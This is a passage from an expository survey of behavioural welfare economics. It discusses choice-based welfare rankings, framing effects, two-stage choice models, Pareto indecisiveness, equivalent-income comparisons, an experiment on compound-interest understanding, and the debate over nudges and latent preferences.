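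The other reply is that the analyst can exclude choices, which never removes a comparison and may add some. Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices mainly when the person misunderstood what was on offer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim excludes only choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options and their outcomes. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes how Raj Chetty and colleagues used this approach to study sales taxes, assuming that shoppers choose correctly when the displayed price includes the tax.

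Bernheim and Rangel are more doubtful about other grounds for excluding choices, such as the person's own decision about which of her choices should count. That decision is one more choice, and adding it to the domain can't rank any more pairs. To give it priority, the analyst needs a reason from outside the person's choices. If the person is time-inconsistent, she must also make the decision in advance, when she already favours waiting.

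Another idea is to follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. This would give Tversky's student a circular ranking again. The analyst would also have to decide what to count. Counting dates would favour patience, since the person is impatient only when a reward is immediate, but many of the decisions she meets in daily life may be about immediate rewards. Her best decisions may also come in a rare frame, such as the only one that presents the facts clearly.

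### The line between an option and a frame

P* depends on what the analyst treats as part of an option. If every detail of the situation were part of the option, no option would ever appear on two menus, so choices could never conflict. But they would also be useless as a guide to other situations.

To separate the option from the frame, Bernheim and Rangel imagine an official choosing on the person's behalf. A car is red or green whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The date on which Ann chooses, or a number she saw just before, concerns her act of choosing, so it belongs to the frame. Bernheim applies the test to hunger, treating Ann's hunger when she eats as part of the option and her hunger when she orders as part of the frame.

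The test works less well when people care about the act of choosing, as people who dread regret do. If an official picks a lottery for someone, that person has no choice of her own to regret, so regret can't be part of the option. If regret leads her to choose differently in different situations, P* leaves the lotteries unranked.

The diner's two orders are easier to accommodate. Bernheim and Rangel include what a person knows about the options in their description of a menu, so the analyst can treat the steak as a different option once the diner has seen the frogs' legs.

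Bernheim replies that every theory of welfare must start by defining the options. Bernheim and Rangel's method works however the analyst defines them, and if two analysts reach different conclusions, they can trace the disagreement to their definitions. This seems right, though it won't help an official who has to act before the analysts agree.

### Rankings that rely on a model of choice

P* uses only choices. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argue in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014) that welfare economics needs a model of how people choose. Their earlier paper, *Categorize Then Choose* (2008), showed what such a model can add.

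They describe a visitor to a new town whose hotel gives her a long list of restaurants. She decides on Italian food and picks the best Italian restaurant. If she had been choosing only between that restaurant and a Mexican one on the list, she would have picked the Mexican one. P* therefore leaves the two unranked. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, a person facing a long menu first discards whole categories, then picks her favourite from what is left. With only two options she has no need to simplify, so her choice between them shows which she prefers. On this account, the Mexican restaurant is better for her.

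The model fits a person's choices exactly when those choices meet the looser condition that Sandroni used for the diner. If the choices between pairs also contain no circle, they give a complete ranking of all the options. Manzini and Mariotti tested this on 158 people at the University of Trento, who chose between plans for paying out €48 in instalments over nine months. They recorded each person's choice from every menu that could be made from four plans. Most people violated the weak axiom, mainly because their choices from larger menus didn't match their choices between pairs. But the large majority met the looser condition.

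The model can't rank anything for the person in Bernheim and Rangel's first example, whose choices between pairs form a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti use the same pattern to show where P* does better, and present their approach as a complement to P*.

A bigger difficulty is that different models can fit the same choices but imply different conclusions about welfare. Vadim Cherepanov, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni proposed a model in which a person considers only the options she can justify to herself, then picks the one she likes best. Suppose a guest always takes an apple when the only alternative is a slice of cake. Manzini and Mariotti's model implies that she prefers the apple, but in the other model she may prefer the cake and be unable to justify taking it. Manzini and Mariotti show that the basic versions of the two models fit exactly the same patterns of choice, so we cannot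 tell from the guest's choices which is right. P* is the same whichever model is true, which Bernheim considers an advantage.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, studied four well-known models in which a person first makes a shortlist, then picks her favourite from it. If her choices are perfectly consistent, we can infer nothing about her preferences under these models, because she might have shortlisted only the option she chose each time.

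Freer and Nosratabadi used data from 113 students at Waseda University in Tokyo, who each chose from 20 menus drawn from ten payment plans. For students whose choices fitted an ordinary preference ranking, that theory revealed the preference in 28 of the 45 possible pairs of plans on average. Each of the four shortlisting models revealed the preference in fewer than one pair on average for the students it fitted. Adding the assumption that everybody shortlists at least two options raised this to about 20% of the pairs, and the models still fitted almost as many students. Manzini and Mariotti's model makes a similar assumption, that nobody discards either option from a menu of two. Much of what such models reveal therefore comes from an assumption about what people pay attention to.

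*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for several models of this type, more than one version generally fits even when the analyst has seen a choice from every possible menu. The analyst then has to decide which version to use for welfare. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* shows, however, that in its model of attention, price changes are enough to infer welfare from choices between two options.

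Bernheim doubts that economists will often know enough about how people think to settle on one model. If they did, he argues, the same evidence would justify excluding some choices, and P* would then generally agree with the model. For example, if we knew that a person chose carefully between two options but took the first acceptable one from any longer menu, we would count only her choices between two options. This answers the objection in principle, but P* then ranks more pairs of options only because the analyst knows how the person makes decisions, and P* was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

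## Partial preferences in a society: too many Pareto optima, and two repairs

P* often leaves two options unranked for one person, and these gaps matter more when an official compares outcomes for many people. When people's choices support fewer comparisons, more outcomes count as generalised Pareto optima. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2014) shows that there can be so many optima that the Pareto criterion no longer helps an official choose between similar policies.

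### Why a range of prices supports each bundle

Suppose Ben and Carla again share ten jars of honey and ten loaves of bread, and each has two frames. Someone with h jars and b loaves has utility ln h + 2 ln b in the first frame and 2 ln h + ln b in the second. The first frame gives bread twice the weight of honey, and the second does the opposite. Because utility depends on the logarithm, ln, each extra jar or loaf adds less than the one before.

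Ben has six jars of honey and four loaves. He would give up to a third of a loaf per jar for a little more honey in the first frame, and up to one and a third loaves per jar in the second.

An indifference curve joins all the bundles that a person finds equally good. Ben has two curves through his bundle, one for each frame, and they cross there because he values honey differently in each frame. Bundles above both curves rank above his own, and bundles below both rank below it. Bundles between the curves are better than his own in one frame and worse in the other, so they are unranked relative to it.

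A price *supports* Ben's bundle if, trading at that price, he could not afford any bundle that ranks above it. If he had a single smooth curve, only one price would support his bundle. But a bundle ranks above Ben's only if it lies above both of his curves. The boundary of the set of such bundles therefore has a corner at his bundle, and any price from 1/3 to 4/3 loaves per jar supports it. At one loaf per jar, for example, he wants to sell honey in the first frame and buy it in the second, so no trade makes him better off in both.

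Mandler finds the same corner in several familiar patterns of choice. For example, people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so at any price between the two amounts they would neither buy nor sell.

### How the optima multiply

Carla has the other four jars and six loaves, and prices from 3/4 to 3 support her bundle. The two ranges overlap from 3/4 to 4/3, so any price in the overlap supports both bundles. This division is therefore a Pareto optimum, for the same reason that a competitive market's division is.

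If we move a tenth of a jar from Carla to Ben, both ranges shift slightly but still overlap, so the new division is also optimal. So is every other division close to the original.

If Ben and Carla gave both goods equal weight in every frame, each bundle would have one supporting price, and the two prices would agree only if Ben had as many loaves as jars, so the optima would form a line. With the two frames, the optima form a band that covers about 43% of the possible divisions. The Pareto criterion still excludes some divisions. If Ben had seven jars and three loaves, he would value a jar at no more than 0.86 loaves and Carla would value it at no less than 1.17, so both would gain in every frame if he traded her some honey for bread.

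An official dividing L goods among I people can choose L(I − 1) amounts freely, because the last person gets whatever is left. Mandler shows that the set of optima usually has this many dimensions too, if frames affect how people trade off every good. With coherent preferences, it normally has only I − 1. For 50 goods and 1,000 people, these framing effects raise the number of dimensions from 999 to 49,950.

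We can't infer the band's width from its number of dimensions. If frames moved Ben's and Carla's valuations by 5% either way, the band would cover about 3% of the possible divisions. But Mandler also shows that in some economies even a small effect of frames makes every division optimal.

Suppose Ben values a jar of honey at 1 loaf of bread and Carla values it at 1.05 loaves, however much of each they have. Without frames, both would gain from trading until Ben ran out of honey or Carla ran out of bread. If frames move each valuation by 0.05 either way, Ben's range is 0.95 to 1.05 and Carla's is 1.00 to 1.10. A price of 1.02 lies in both ranges whatever they have, so it supports every division of the bread and honey, and every division is optimal.

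### A small externality

When one person's activity harms another who has no say in it, economists call the harm an externality and normally recommend a tax or some other remedy. Mandler points out that a Pareto optimum of this kind will usually remain optimal after a small externality is introduced.

Suppose Ben and Carla each have five jars of honey and five loaves, and every jar Ben owns attracts wasps that bother Carla as much as losing 0.05 loaves would. If both gave the goods equal weight in every frame, each would value a jar at one loaf. Carla could then give Ben slightly more than a loaf each for some of his jars. Both would gain, because Carla would also have fewer wasps, so the equal division would no longer be optimal.

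With the two frames, Ben values a jar at 0.5 to 2 loaves, and taking one from him is worth 0.55 to 2.05 loaves to Carla. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the division remains optimal. The Pareto criterion would give the official a reason to act only if the damage exceeded 1.5 loaves per jar.

This doesn't mean the official should ignore the wasps. A small subsidy for Ben's honey would also satisfy the criterion, although it would bring more wasps. An official who treats "Pareto optimal" as a recommendation will tend to defend whatever policy is already in place. Mandler adds that much the same problem arises when people have consistent preferences but officials are unsure what those preferences are, if the officials refuse to harm anyone under any preferences that person might have.

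### Adding up gains within groups of goods

*Distributive Justice for Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Mandler, 2020) proposes a remedy that adds up utilities separately for each *group* of goods. A group may be a single good, or everything a person consumes in one year. Each person has a cardinal utility function for each group, and frames change only the weights on the groups. Ben and Carla fit this description, with honey as one group and bread as the other. So do people who discount the future by β and δ, because the utility they get from one period's consumption stays the same while the weights on later periods change.

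The official decides how Ben's gains from honey compare with Carla's, and does the same for bread, but doesn't have to compare honey with bread. One division then ranks above another if its total is higher for at least one group and lower for none.

Suppose the official counts Ben and Carla equally. The honey total is highest when each has five jars, however they share the bread, and the bread total is highest when each has five loaves. The equal division therefore ranks above every other division, so it is the only optimum.

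Mandler proves that there is always exactly one optimum under three conditions:

- *separability*: the utility a person gets from a group depends only on the goods in that group;
- *strict concavity*: a mixture of two different bundles from a group gives more utility than the average of the two, which for a single good means that each extra unit adds less;
- *continuity*: small changes in consumption don't make utility jump.

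Separability lets the official maximise each group's total without affecting the others, and strict concavity gives each total only one maximum. If utility were proportional to the amount of honey and the official counted everyone equally, every division of the honey would give the same total.

The ranking is still incomplete, so Danan's impossibility theorem doesn't apply. For example, the ranking can't compare giving Ben six jars and five loaves with giving him five jars and six loaves, because the first has the higher bread total and the second the higher honey total. It may therefore not help an official who can't reach the optimum choose among the remaining options.

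Without separability, there can be many optima. If honey tastes better with bread, the division with the highest honey total may not have the highest bread total, and a line of compromises may be optimal. Mandler shows that if each of L goods is its own group and all of them interact, the set of optimal combinations of group totals has at most L − 1 dimensions, however many people there are. With 50 goods, the limit is 49 dimensions. If only honey and bread interact, the limit is one. Here too, a set with few dimensions may contain very different divisions.

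The value judgement in this method is how to compare one person's utility with another's. If the official counts Carla's utility from honey twice, the best division gives her 6⅔ jars and Ben 3⅓. Neither person's choices show which weighting is right, just as nothing in Carla's choices fixed the size of her units in the village. The official now has to make such a comparison for every group of goods. Mandler thinks this should be easier than comparing people's utility from all goods at once, and that seems right for groups such as health care or schooling. Adding up utilities also gives no special priority to people who are badly off.

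The official may also overrule both people. Suppose that in every frame Ben gives honey twice the weight of bread, and Carla does the opposite. The official's optimum, equal shares, is then not a Pareto optimum, because Ben would give up to two loaves for a jar that Carla would trade for half a loaf. A strict utilitarian would side with the official. Mandler proves that under separability and strict concavity this conflict disappears once everybody's preferences are indefinite enough that their range of weights includes weights that fit the official's comparisons.

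Mandler's method helps only with dividing things up. It can't determine how much a society should invest for the future, or how much consumption it should give up to reduce carbon pollution, if people themselves don't know. It doesn't help the village choose between a park and a library either.

Another difficulty is that people's utilities may reflect past inequality. In *Behavioural utilitarianism and distributive justice* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2022), utility depends on what a person consumes minus a fraction of what they are used to. Suppose the fraction is one half and two people share one unit of a good in each period, with the first used to 0.9 and the second to 0.1. The sum of utilities is then highest if the first gets 0.7 and the second 0.3. As their habits adjust, the gap shrinks but never closes.

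The people in this model have complete preferences, so the model doesn't bear on the number of Pareto optima. But it shows that an official who takes utilities as they are will give more to people who are used to having more. Galanis and Veneziani suggest that the official might discount preferences that come from past injustice, but deciding how much to discount them would require a further value judgement.

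### Comparing lives by equivalent income

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution*, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) compare people using their preferences between kinds of life, such as combinations of income and health, rather than utility numbers. They first assume that these preferences are coherent.

Under the *preference principle*, if two people with the same preferences agree that one of their lives is better than the other, the person with that life is better off. We could add a *dominance principle* to compare people with different preferences, under which anyone with more of everything is better off, but it conflicts with the preference principle.

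Suppose Ann would rather have €1,000 a month and a health score of 80 than €2,100 and a score of 50. Ben would rather have €2,000 and a score of 45 than €1,100 and a score of 85.

1. Ann is better off with €1,000 and 80 than with €2,100 and 50, because she prefers it.
2. Ann with €2,100 and 50 is better off than Ben with €2,000 and 45, because she has more of both.
3. Ben is better off with €2,000 and 45 than with €1,100 and 85, because he prefers it.
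4. Ben with €1,100 and 85 is better off than Ann with €1,000 and 80, because he has more of both.

These comparisons form a cycle. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert keep the preference principle and apply dominance only to a chosen set of lives that can be ranked from worst to best, such as lives in perfect health with different incomes. To compare two people, we find the life in this set that each considers as good as their own. Suppose Ann has €2,000 a month and a bad back, and considers this as good as €1,500 a month in perfect health. Her *healthy-equivalent income* is then €1,500 a month.

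Fleurbaey and Schokkaert choose perfect health for an ethical reason. If the set included lives in poor health, two people with the same income and illness could count as equally well off even if one of them minded the illness much more.

With partial preferences, Ann has a range instead of a single figure. Suppose her present life ranks above a healthy life on less than €1,400 and below one on more than €1,800, and is unranked against a healthy life on any amount in between. Her range is then €1,400 to €1,800. If Ben's whole range lies below hers, she is better off. If the ranges overlap, the two principles alone don't determine who is better off, so Fleurbaey and Schokkaert offer two further rules.

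Under their *safety principle*, a person counts as worse off if more precise information about that person's preferences alone could show it. The official therefore compares the lower ends of the ranges. A more cautious version, *super safety*, ranks Ann above Ben only if both ends of her range are at least as high as his and at least one is higher. The table shows whether each rule ranks Ann, whose range is €1,400 to €1,800, above Ben.

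| Ben's range | Basic principles | With safety | With super safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000–1,300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| €1,200–1,600 | No | Yes | Yes |
| €1,200–2,000 | No | Yes | No |

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert use three conditions to rank outcomes for a society. First, if everybody unambiguously prefers one outcome to another, society does too. Second, the social ranking of two outcomes depends only on which lives each person cannot rank against the life they have in each outcome. Third, transferring income from a richer person to a poorer one never makes the outcome worse, as long as the richer person stays at least as rich as the other and the two are either both in perfect health or have the same preferences and the same health.

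These conditions imply that one outcome is better than another whenever the lowest lower end of anyone's range in the first exceeds the lowest upper end of anyone's range in the second. Suppose the worst-off person's range is €1,000 to €1,300 under one policy and €700 to €900 under another. The first policy is better, even if it costs Carla far more than the worst-off person gains. This conclusion is strong, although the condition about transfers looks mild, and anyone who finds it too extreme must reject at least one of the conditions.

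The official can't derive from people's choices the judgements that perfect health should be the reference, that such transfers are good or that a safety principle should apply. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert say so openly and consider it an advantage, because others can then debate these judgements. They also assume that P* is transitive and that more of everything always ranks higher. Both assumptions can fail, as they did for the person whose choices between pairs formed a cycle and for the time-inconsistent person choosing between €20 and €21.

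*Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) applied the approach to 2,050 Dutch adults. Each compared their own life with an imaginary one that had perfect health and social relations but a lower income. The computer adjusted the imaginary income for up to ten rounds to narrow the person's range, and 26% answered "don't know" at least once. In about 88% of pairs of people, one person's whole range lay above the other's, so the most demanding rule ranked most pairs.

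The choice of rule mattered much more for finding the worst-off. Among the tenth of people whose lower ends were lowest, 65% had answered "don't know", and the average income was €1,606 a month, not far below the sample average of €1,798. Among the tenth whose upper ends were lowest, only 20% had answered "don't know", and the average income was €1,075. Fewer than half the people in one group were also in the other. The safety principle, which Fleurbaey and Schokkaert meant to protect people who might be very badly off, mostly gave priority to people who were unsure.

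The survey method explains part of this result. The first question offered half the person's present income, and a "don't know" ended the questions. Someone who gave that answer to the first question therefore had a range from zero to their full income, and counted as having nothing when measured by the lower end. More questions might have narrowed the range. The survey also used a single format, so it didn't measure how much the ranges would change across frames. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that the first income shown may have pulled later answers towards it, much as the social security numbers influenced the prices people gave for wine.

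An official who needs a complete ranking can use a weighted average of the two ends, but Burone and Decancq argue that no choice of weight is neutral. They also warn that if people know the official favours those with low lower ends, they will have a reason to say "don't know".

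## The compound-interest experiment: can mistakes be separated from preferences?

Mandler, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert rely on an official's value judgements to compare outcomes that people's choices leave unranked. An analyst can also rank more outcomes by discarding the choices people made by mistake and applying P* to the rest, but this requires knowing which choices were mistakes. Bernheim and two colleagues ran an experiment that shows how an analyst might identify them, and Sugden uses the same experiment to argue that the method assumes too much about how people think.

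### One investment, two descriptions

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, asked people how much money now would be worth as much to them as a payment in 36 or 72 days. They described each payment in two ways. The payout version stated the amount, such as $16 in 72 days. The rate version stated the investment terms instead, such as $2 invested for 72 days at 3% a day, compounded daily.

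With compound interest, each day's interest earns interest from then on, so the $2 grows to about $16.80. (The researchers set the amounts with a rule of thumb and allowed for the small differences in their analysis.) Someone who forgets to compound and adds 3% of the original $2 each day would expect only $6.32.

Each participant valued ten such pairs. The researchers shuffled the order and did not mention that the two versions matched. Participants had a 75% chance of receiving what they had chosen in one randomly selected decision, which gave them a reason to answer carefully.

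The researchers recruited 504 US residents in 2014 and another 401 in 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They excluded roughly a tenth, mostly people who switched back and forth within a single list of choices. Before the valuations, all participants took a short course. In 2014, one group watched a video about compound interest, taken from a popular investment guide, while a control group watched a video about index funds. In 2018, the researchers split the compound-interest video into three parts and added six practice questions with automatic feedback. That year's control group took a similar course on spreading money across investments. The experiment ended with a test that included five questions on compound interest.

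### Measuring the harm in dollars

Ambuehl and colleagues treat a person's valuation of the payout version as correct and measure how far their valuation of the matching investment is from it. Suppose Ben values the $16 payout at $11 but the matching investment at only $8. If someone offers him the investment for $9, he turns it down and misses a gain of $2. His loss is greatest, almost $3, when the price is just above $8. If he had valued the investment at $14, he could have overpaid by up to $3. Either way, the most he can lose is the gap between his two valuations. If every price in the range is equally likely, his expected loss is proportional to the square of the gap.

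The table shows the average results. The researchers divided each valuation by the payout, so the last three rows are in cents per dollar of payout.

| | 2014 control | 2014 video | 2018 control | 2018 video and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Value in rate version | 59 | 73 | 60 | 75 |
| Value in payout version | 72 | 73 | 73 | 80 |
| Gap between the two | 24 | 23 | 26 | 19 |

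In the 2014 control group, the average gap is 24 cents, although the two average valuations differ by only 13 cents. The gap is larger because some people valued the rate version too low and others too high, and it counts errors in both directions. It also counts random noise in people's answers.

The two courses worked equally well when judged by test scores or by how much more people were willing to give up for compound interest. But only the course with practice questions significantly reduced the gap, by about 28%. The video alone raised valuations even among people who had already valued the investments correctly or too highly, so it helped some people and harmed others. Ambuehl and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2022.

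Two more groups in 2014 watched shortened versions of the video. One version taught a rule for calculating how fast money doubles. It raised test scores to 3.2 but had no clear effect on valuations. The other left out the rule and kept the rhetoric, such as a remark attributed to Albert Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. The group that watched it scored only 2.5 on the test, but its valuations in the rate version rose to 78 cents and its average gap fell to 20 cents, significantly below the control group's.

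So a smaller gap doesn't show that people understand their options better, because enthusiasm can push a low valuation towards the right figure by luck. Bernheim can accept this, because the gap measures how much people stand to lose, and such a push reduces that loss even if nobody learns anything. But the gap measures the loss correctly only if the payout valuation is the right figure.

### When does a choice count as a mistake?

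Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then infer the true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim points out that this is circular, and proposes a test that doesn't mention preferences. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- the person misunderstood the options or their outcomes, given the information available to them;
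- the person would have chosen another available option in a setting without that misunderstanding.

Bernheim illustrates the test with a woman called Norma, who chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both boxes earlier, but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she picks the yellow box. If she looked again, she would pick the red one. An analyst can therefore discard her first choice and conclude that the red box is better for her.

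Bernheim calls Norma's judgement about the boxes *indirect*, because she cares about the boxes only for the fruit inside, and her judgement about the fruit *direct*. He argues that behavioural economics has found plenty of faulty indirect judgements but no faulty direct ones. If Norma knows what apples and pears taste like and prefers pears, an economist who thinks she should prefer apples merely disagrees with her.

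Regret alone doesn't show that someone made a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may just feel differently now. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears, we know what went wrong. An analyst can also ask her beforehand what she thinks is in the boxes, test whether she understands the relevant principles, or study what people in her position notice and remember.

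Bernheim applies this standard strictly. In the sales-tax study by Chetty and colleagues, shoppers bought less when the displayed price included the tax. The researchers trusted those choices over the ones made when the tax was left off, but their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim notes that including the tax in the price might instead make shoppers think about handing money to the government, which they may dislike. If so, the two displays lead people to weigh the purchase differently, and neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

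The same doubt applies to the two versions of an investment. Bernheim grants that a gap between them does not by itself show which valuation is wrong, since each version may draw attention to different aspects of having money later. But if Ben fails the test of compound interest, we have grounds for thinking that he misunderstood the rate version, and none for thinking that he misunderstood an offer of $16 in 72 days. We can then discard his valuation of the rate version and keep the other.

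### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the way most behavioural economists handle inconsistent choices. These economists assume that people have *latent preferences* but fail to act on them because of errors of information, attention or self-control. *Preference purification* means reconstructing those preferences by removing the supposed effects of the errors.

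One of their examples is a proposal by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The doctor uses the answers to estimate a psychological model in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then replaces those two features with the values that expected utility theory requires, and treats the result as what the patient wants.

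Infante and colleagues argue that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Economists have used experiments to describe the shell in detail, but they say almost nothing about how the agent inside reasons or why its reasoning should produce coherent preferences.

They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact. He is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether the cake's position would still affect SuperReasoner. Joe may well know all about cream cake already, but its position changes how much attention he gives to the pleasure of eating it. No extra fact or calculation determines how much that pleasure should count against his health.

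SuperReasoner might notice the effect of the cake's position and decide to resist it, so the argument doesn't prove that his choices would depend on it. But someone who wants to purify Joe's preferences has to show that perfect reasoning would lead him to one particular ranking, and the economists whom Infante and colleagues discuss don't show this. This objection applies especially to the doctor's method, which treats violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition as errors, although people who saw their own violations in the experiments described earlier mostly didn't correct them.

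Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity, because the tariffs are confusing, has probably made a mistake. In cases like this, nobody needs to describe an inner agent, because which tariff is cheapest doesn't depend on what the customer thinks.

They contrast this with a well-known experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median value was $7.12 among students who already had the mug and were deciding whether to sell it, and $3.12 among students choosing between the mug and money. Both groups knew what the mug was, so no fact would show which figure is too high or too low.

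### Is the payout version privileged?

Sugden accepts that there may be no objection to discarding Norma's choice of the yellow box, but considers the compound-interest experiment a harder case. Investment firms describe the same fund both by its annual return and by what $1,000 invested some years ago would be worth now. Sugden compares the two descriptions to two languages. The mathematics of compound interest translates between them, but neither is more correct than the other. If someone cares only about when money comes in and goes out, we could equally well say that they care about the payout or the rate of return.

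Sugden also doubts that ordinary people think the way the method requires. An economist would work out what the investment pays and then discount that sum for the delay. The first step is factual and the second expresses a preference, so the economist could correct the first without changing the second. But someone with no training in finance may never separate the two steps. Sugden thinks the researchers see that such people don't know the mathematics economists use, and infer from this alone that they make mistakes in everyday decisions.

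*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies that the method corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves direct judgements alone. The method does assume that participants care about how much money they receive now and later, which Bernheim considers modest. Bernheim also suggests a way to test whether the two descriptions are equally good. Someone offered the rate version may be willing to pay to learn the final sum, while someone offered the payout version may see no point in paying to learn the original investment and the interest rate.

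That seems a good answer to the comparison with languages. If Ben knows only that $2 will earn 3% a day for 72 days, he can't tell whether the proceeds will cover a $10 bill until he learns that he will get $16. If he expects $6.32, he is wrong about what he will receive, however we describe the investment.

Sugden's point about how people think is harder to answer. Ben may never form a belief about the payout. He may feel that 3% a day sounds attractive and name a figure. We can't learn whether he did this from the test at the end of the experiment, because its questions were about matters such as how long an investment takes to double. Bernheim could still say that Ben failed to use information he had. But the analyst then has no false belief to correct, and can only assume that Ben would value the investment the same as the payout if he understood it.

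The 2018 results cast doubt on this assumption. The course with practice questions also raised the value people put on plain payouts. On average, the control group valued payouts in 72 days at 70 cents per dollar, while people who had taken the course valued them at 78 cents. Valuing an offer of $16 in 72 days requires no knowledge of compound interest, so the course must have changed something else. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that learning about compound interest may make people pay more attention to the future in general.

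They adjust for this by dividing each gap by the person's payout valuation, and the course still reduces the average gap by about a third. The adjustment lets them compare the courses, but it doesn't establish whether a person should value the $16 at about $11.15 or about $12.45, the figures the two averages imply. If Ben gave one answer before the course and the other after, and understood the offer both times, Bernheim's test would exclude neither answer. P* would then not rank the payout against any sum between the two.

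People also discounted the future very steeply, valuing a dollar in 36 days at only about 75 cents. Ambuehl and colleagues suspect that some participants gave too much weight to the present or doubted that the money would come. They deal with such errors by imagining that someone else will correct them, as engineers designing a rocket's guidance system assume that other teams will get the engines right.

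Suppose Ben gives future money only 80% of the weight he would give it without this bias, and thinks a certain payment has only a 90% chance of arriving. Together, these errors shrink his valuations of both versions to roughly 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of what they would otherwise be, so without the errors his $3 gap would be about $4.17. The multiplier is the same for every course, so the course that reduces his observed gap most also reduces the corrected gap most, even if we don't know the multiplier.

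With many people, the result also depends on how the other errors are related to the gap. The researchers admit that treating the two as unrelated would be a strong assumption, but a weaker one is enough to rank the courses.

This reasoning makes the comparison of courses more reliable, but it again relies on a latent preference. The corrected gap depends on what Ben would choose if he made no other errors, and nobody has observed those choices. Ambuehl and colleagues must assume that a single error-free utility function exists and that the courses don't change it. Bernheim's simpler method of discarding a choice when someone misread the options doesn't need that assumption.

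### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought latent preferences into politics with their book *Nudge* (2008). They recommend policies, such as a new default for pension saving, that steer people towards better decisions without removing options or changing incentives much. They call this *libertarian paternalism*. The aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues interpret this standard as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

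Sugden (2017), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, accuses them of switching between two interpretations of that phrase. Under the first, the phrase covers a wide range of nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. Under the second, people really do want to make the choices they are nudged towards, but this is true in far fewer cases than the book suggests.

Sunstein's reply, *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2017), distinguishes three kinds of cases. In the first, people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. In the second, people have a self-control problem that they would like help with. In the third, people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

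Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes one of Sunstein's examples of the last kind. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in an expensive plan with better cover, and she is just as happy to stay in it. She therefore approves of whichever plan she gets. For such cases, Sunstein suggests finding out directly which plan makes people's lives go better, or looking at what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

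According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden answers that if Mary's judgements depend on the context, we can't use them to decide which context to put her in. This seems right, and Sunstein partly concedes it with his suggestions. An inquiry into what makes Mary's life go better may be worthwhile, but it no longer uses her own judgement as the standard. Active choice does use people's judgements, but it is one more frame, with no obvious priority over the others.

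In a later exchange, Sunstein argued more bluntly that people's errors are often too obvious and too harmful for us to wait for philosophers to define error. Sugden found this frustrating because he was criticizing how Thaler and Sunstein had justified their own proposals. Sunstein's reply is somewhat convincing when a patient misreads a medicine label, because everyone can agree on the error without a theory, but much less so when people disagree about whether there was an error.

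Bernheim tries to evaluate nudges without relying on an official's idea of a good decision. Suppose a man who knows little about finance saves nothing when left alone, but saves 10% of his income after seeing advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships. He doesn't understand his options in either case. Now suppose he goes through the facts with a neutral adviser, shows that he understands them, and decides to save 8%. If he would also pick 10% over nothing when those are the only choices, the advertisements improve his decision even though they teach him nothing.

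We can judge the advertisements by the man's own informed choice, which is an advantage over Mary's case, but only if different neutral advisers would lead him to similar answers. If he saves 8% after a session that begins with his retirement and nothing after one that begins with this month's bills, and he understands everything both times, his choices no longer show whether the advertisements helped.

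### Desires instead of latent preferences

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives it. Thoma begins with a dilemma for anyone who says people have latent preferences. If these are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against a judgement they have made, which is rarely plausible. If they are only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who had all publicly available information might have no desire to read, but this doesn't show that reading is a waste of time for the rest of us.

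Thoma proposes basing welfare on desires about the features of options, such as a snack's taste, price and healthiness. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose, and can make mistakes in doing so. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because she wrongly thinks they contain meat. She already wants something sweet and meat-free, so we can call her choice a mistake by her own standards without assuming she secretly prefers mince pies.

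Desires often don't determine a complete ranking. One snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another cheap and tasty but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. A person may have no definite view about how to trade off health, taste and price. A welfare economist who assigns her a complete latent preference is then inventing rankings she doesn't have. P* avoids this because it can leave the snacks unranked.

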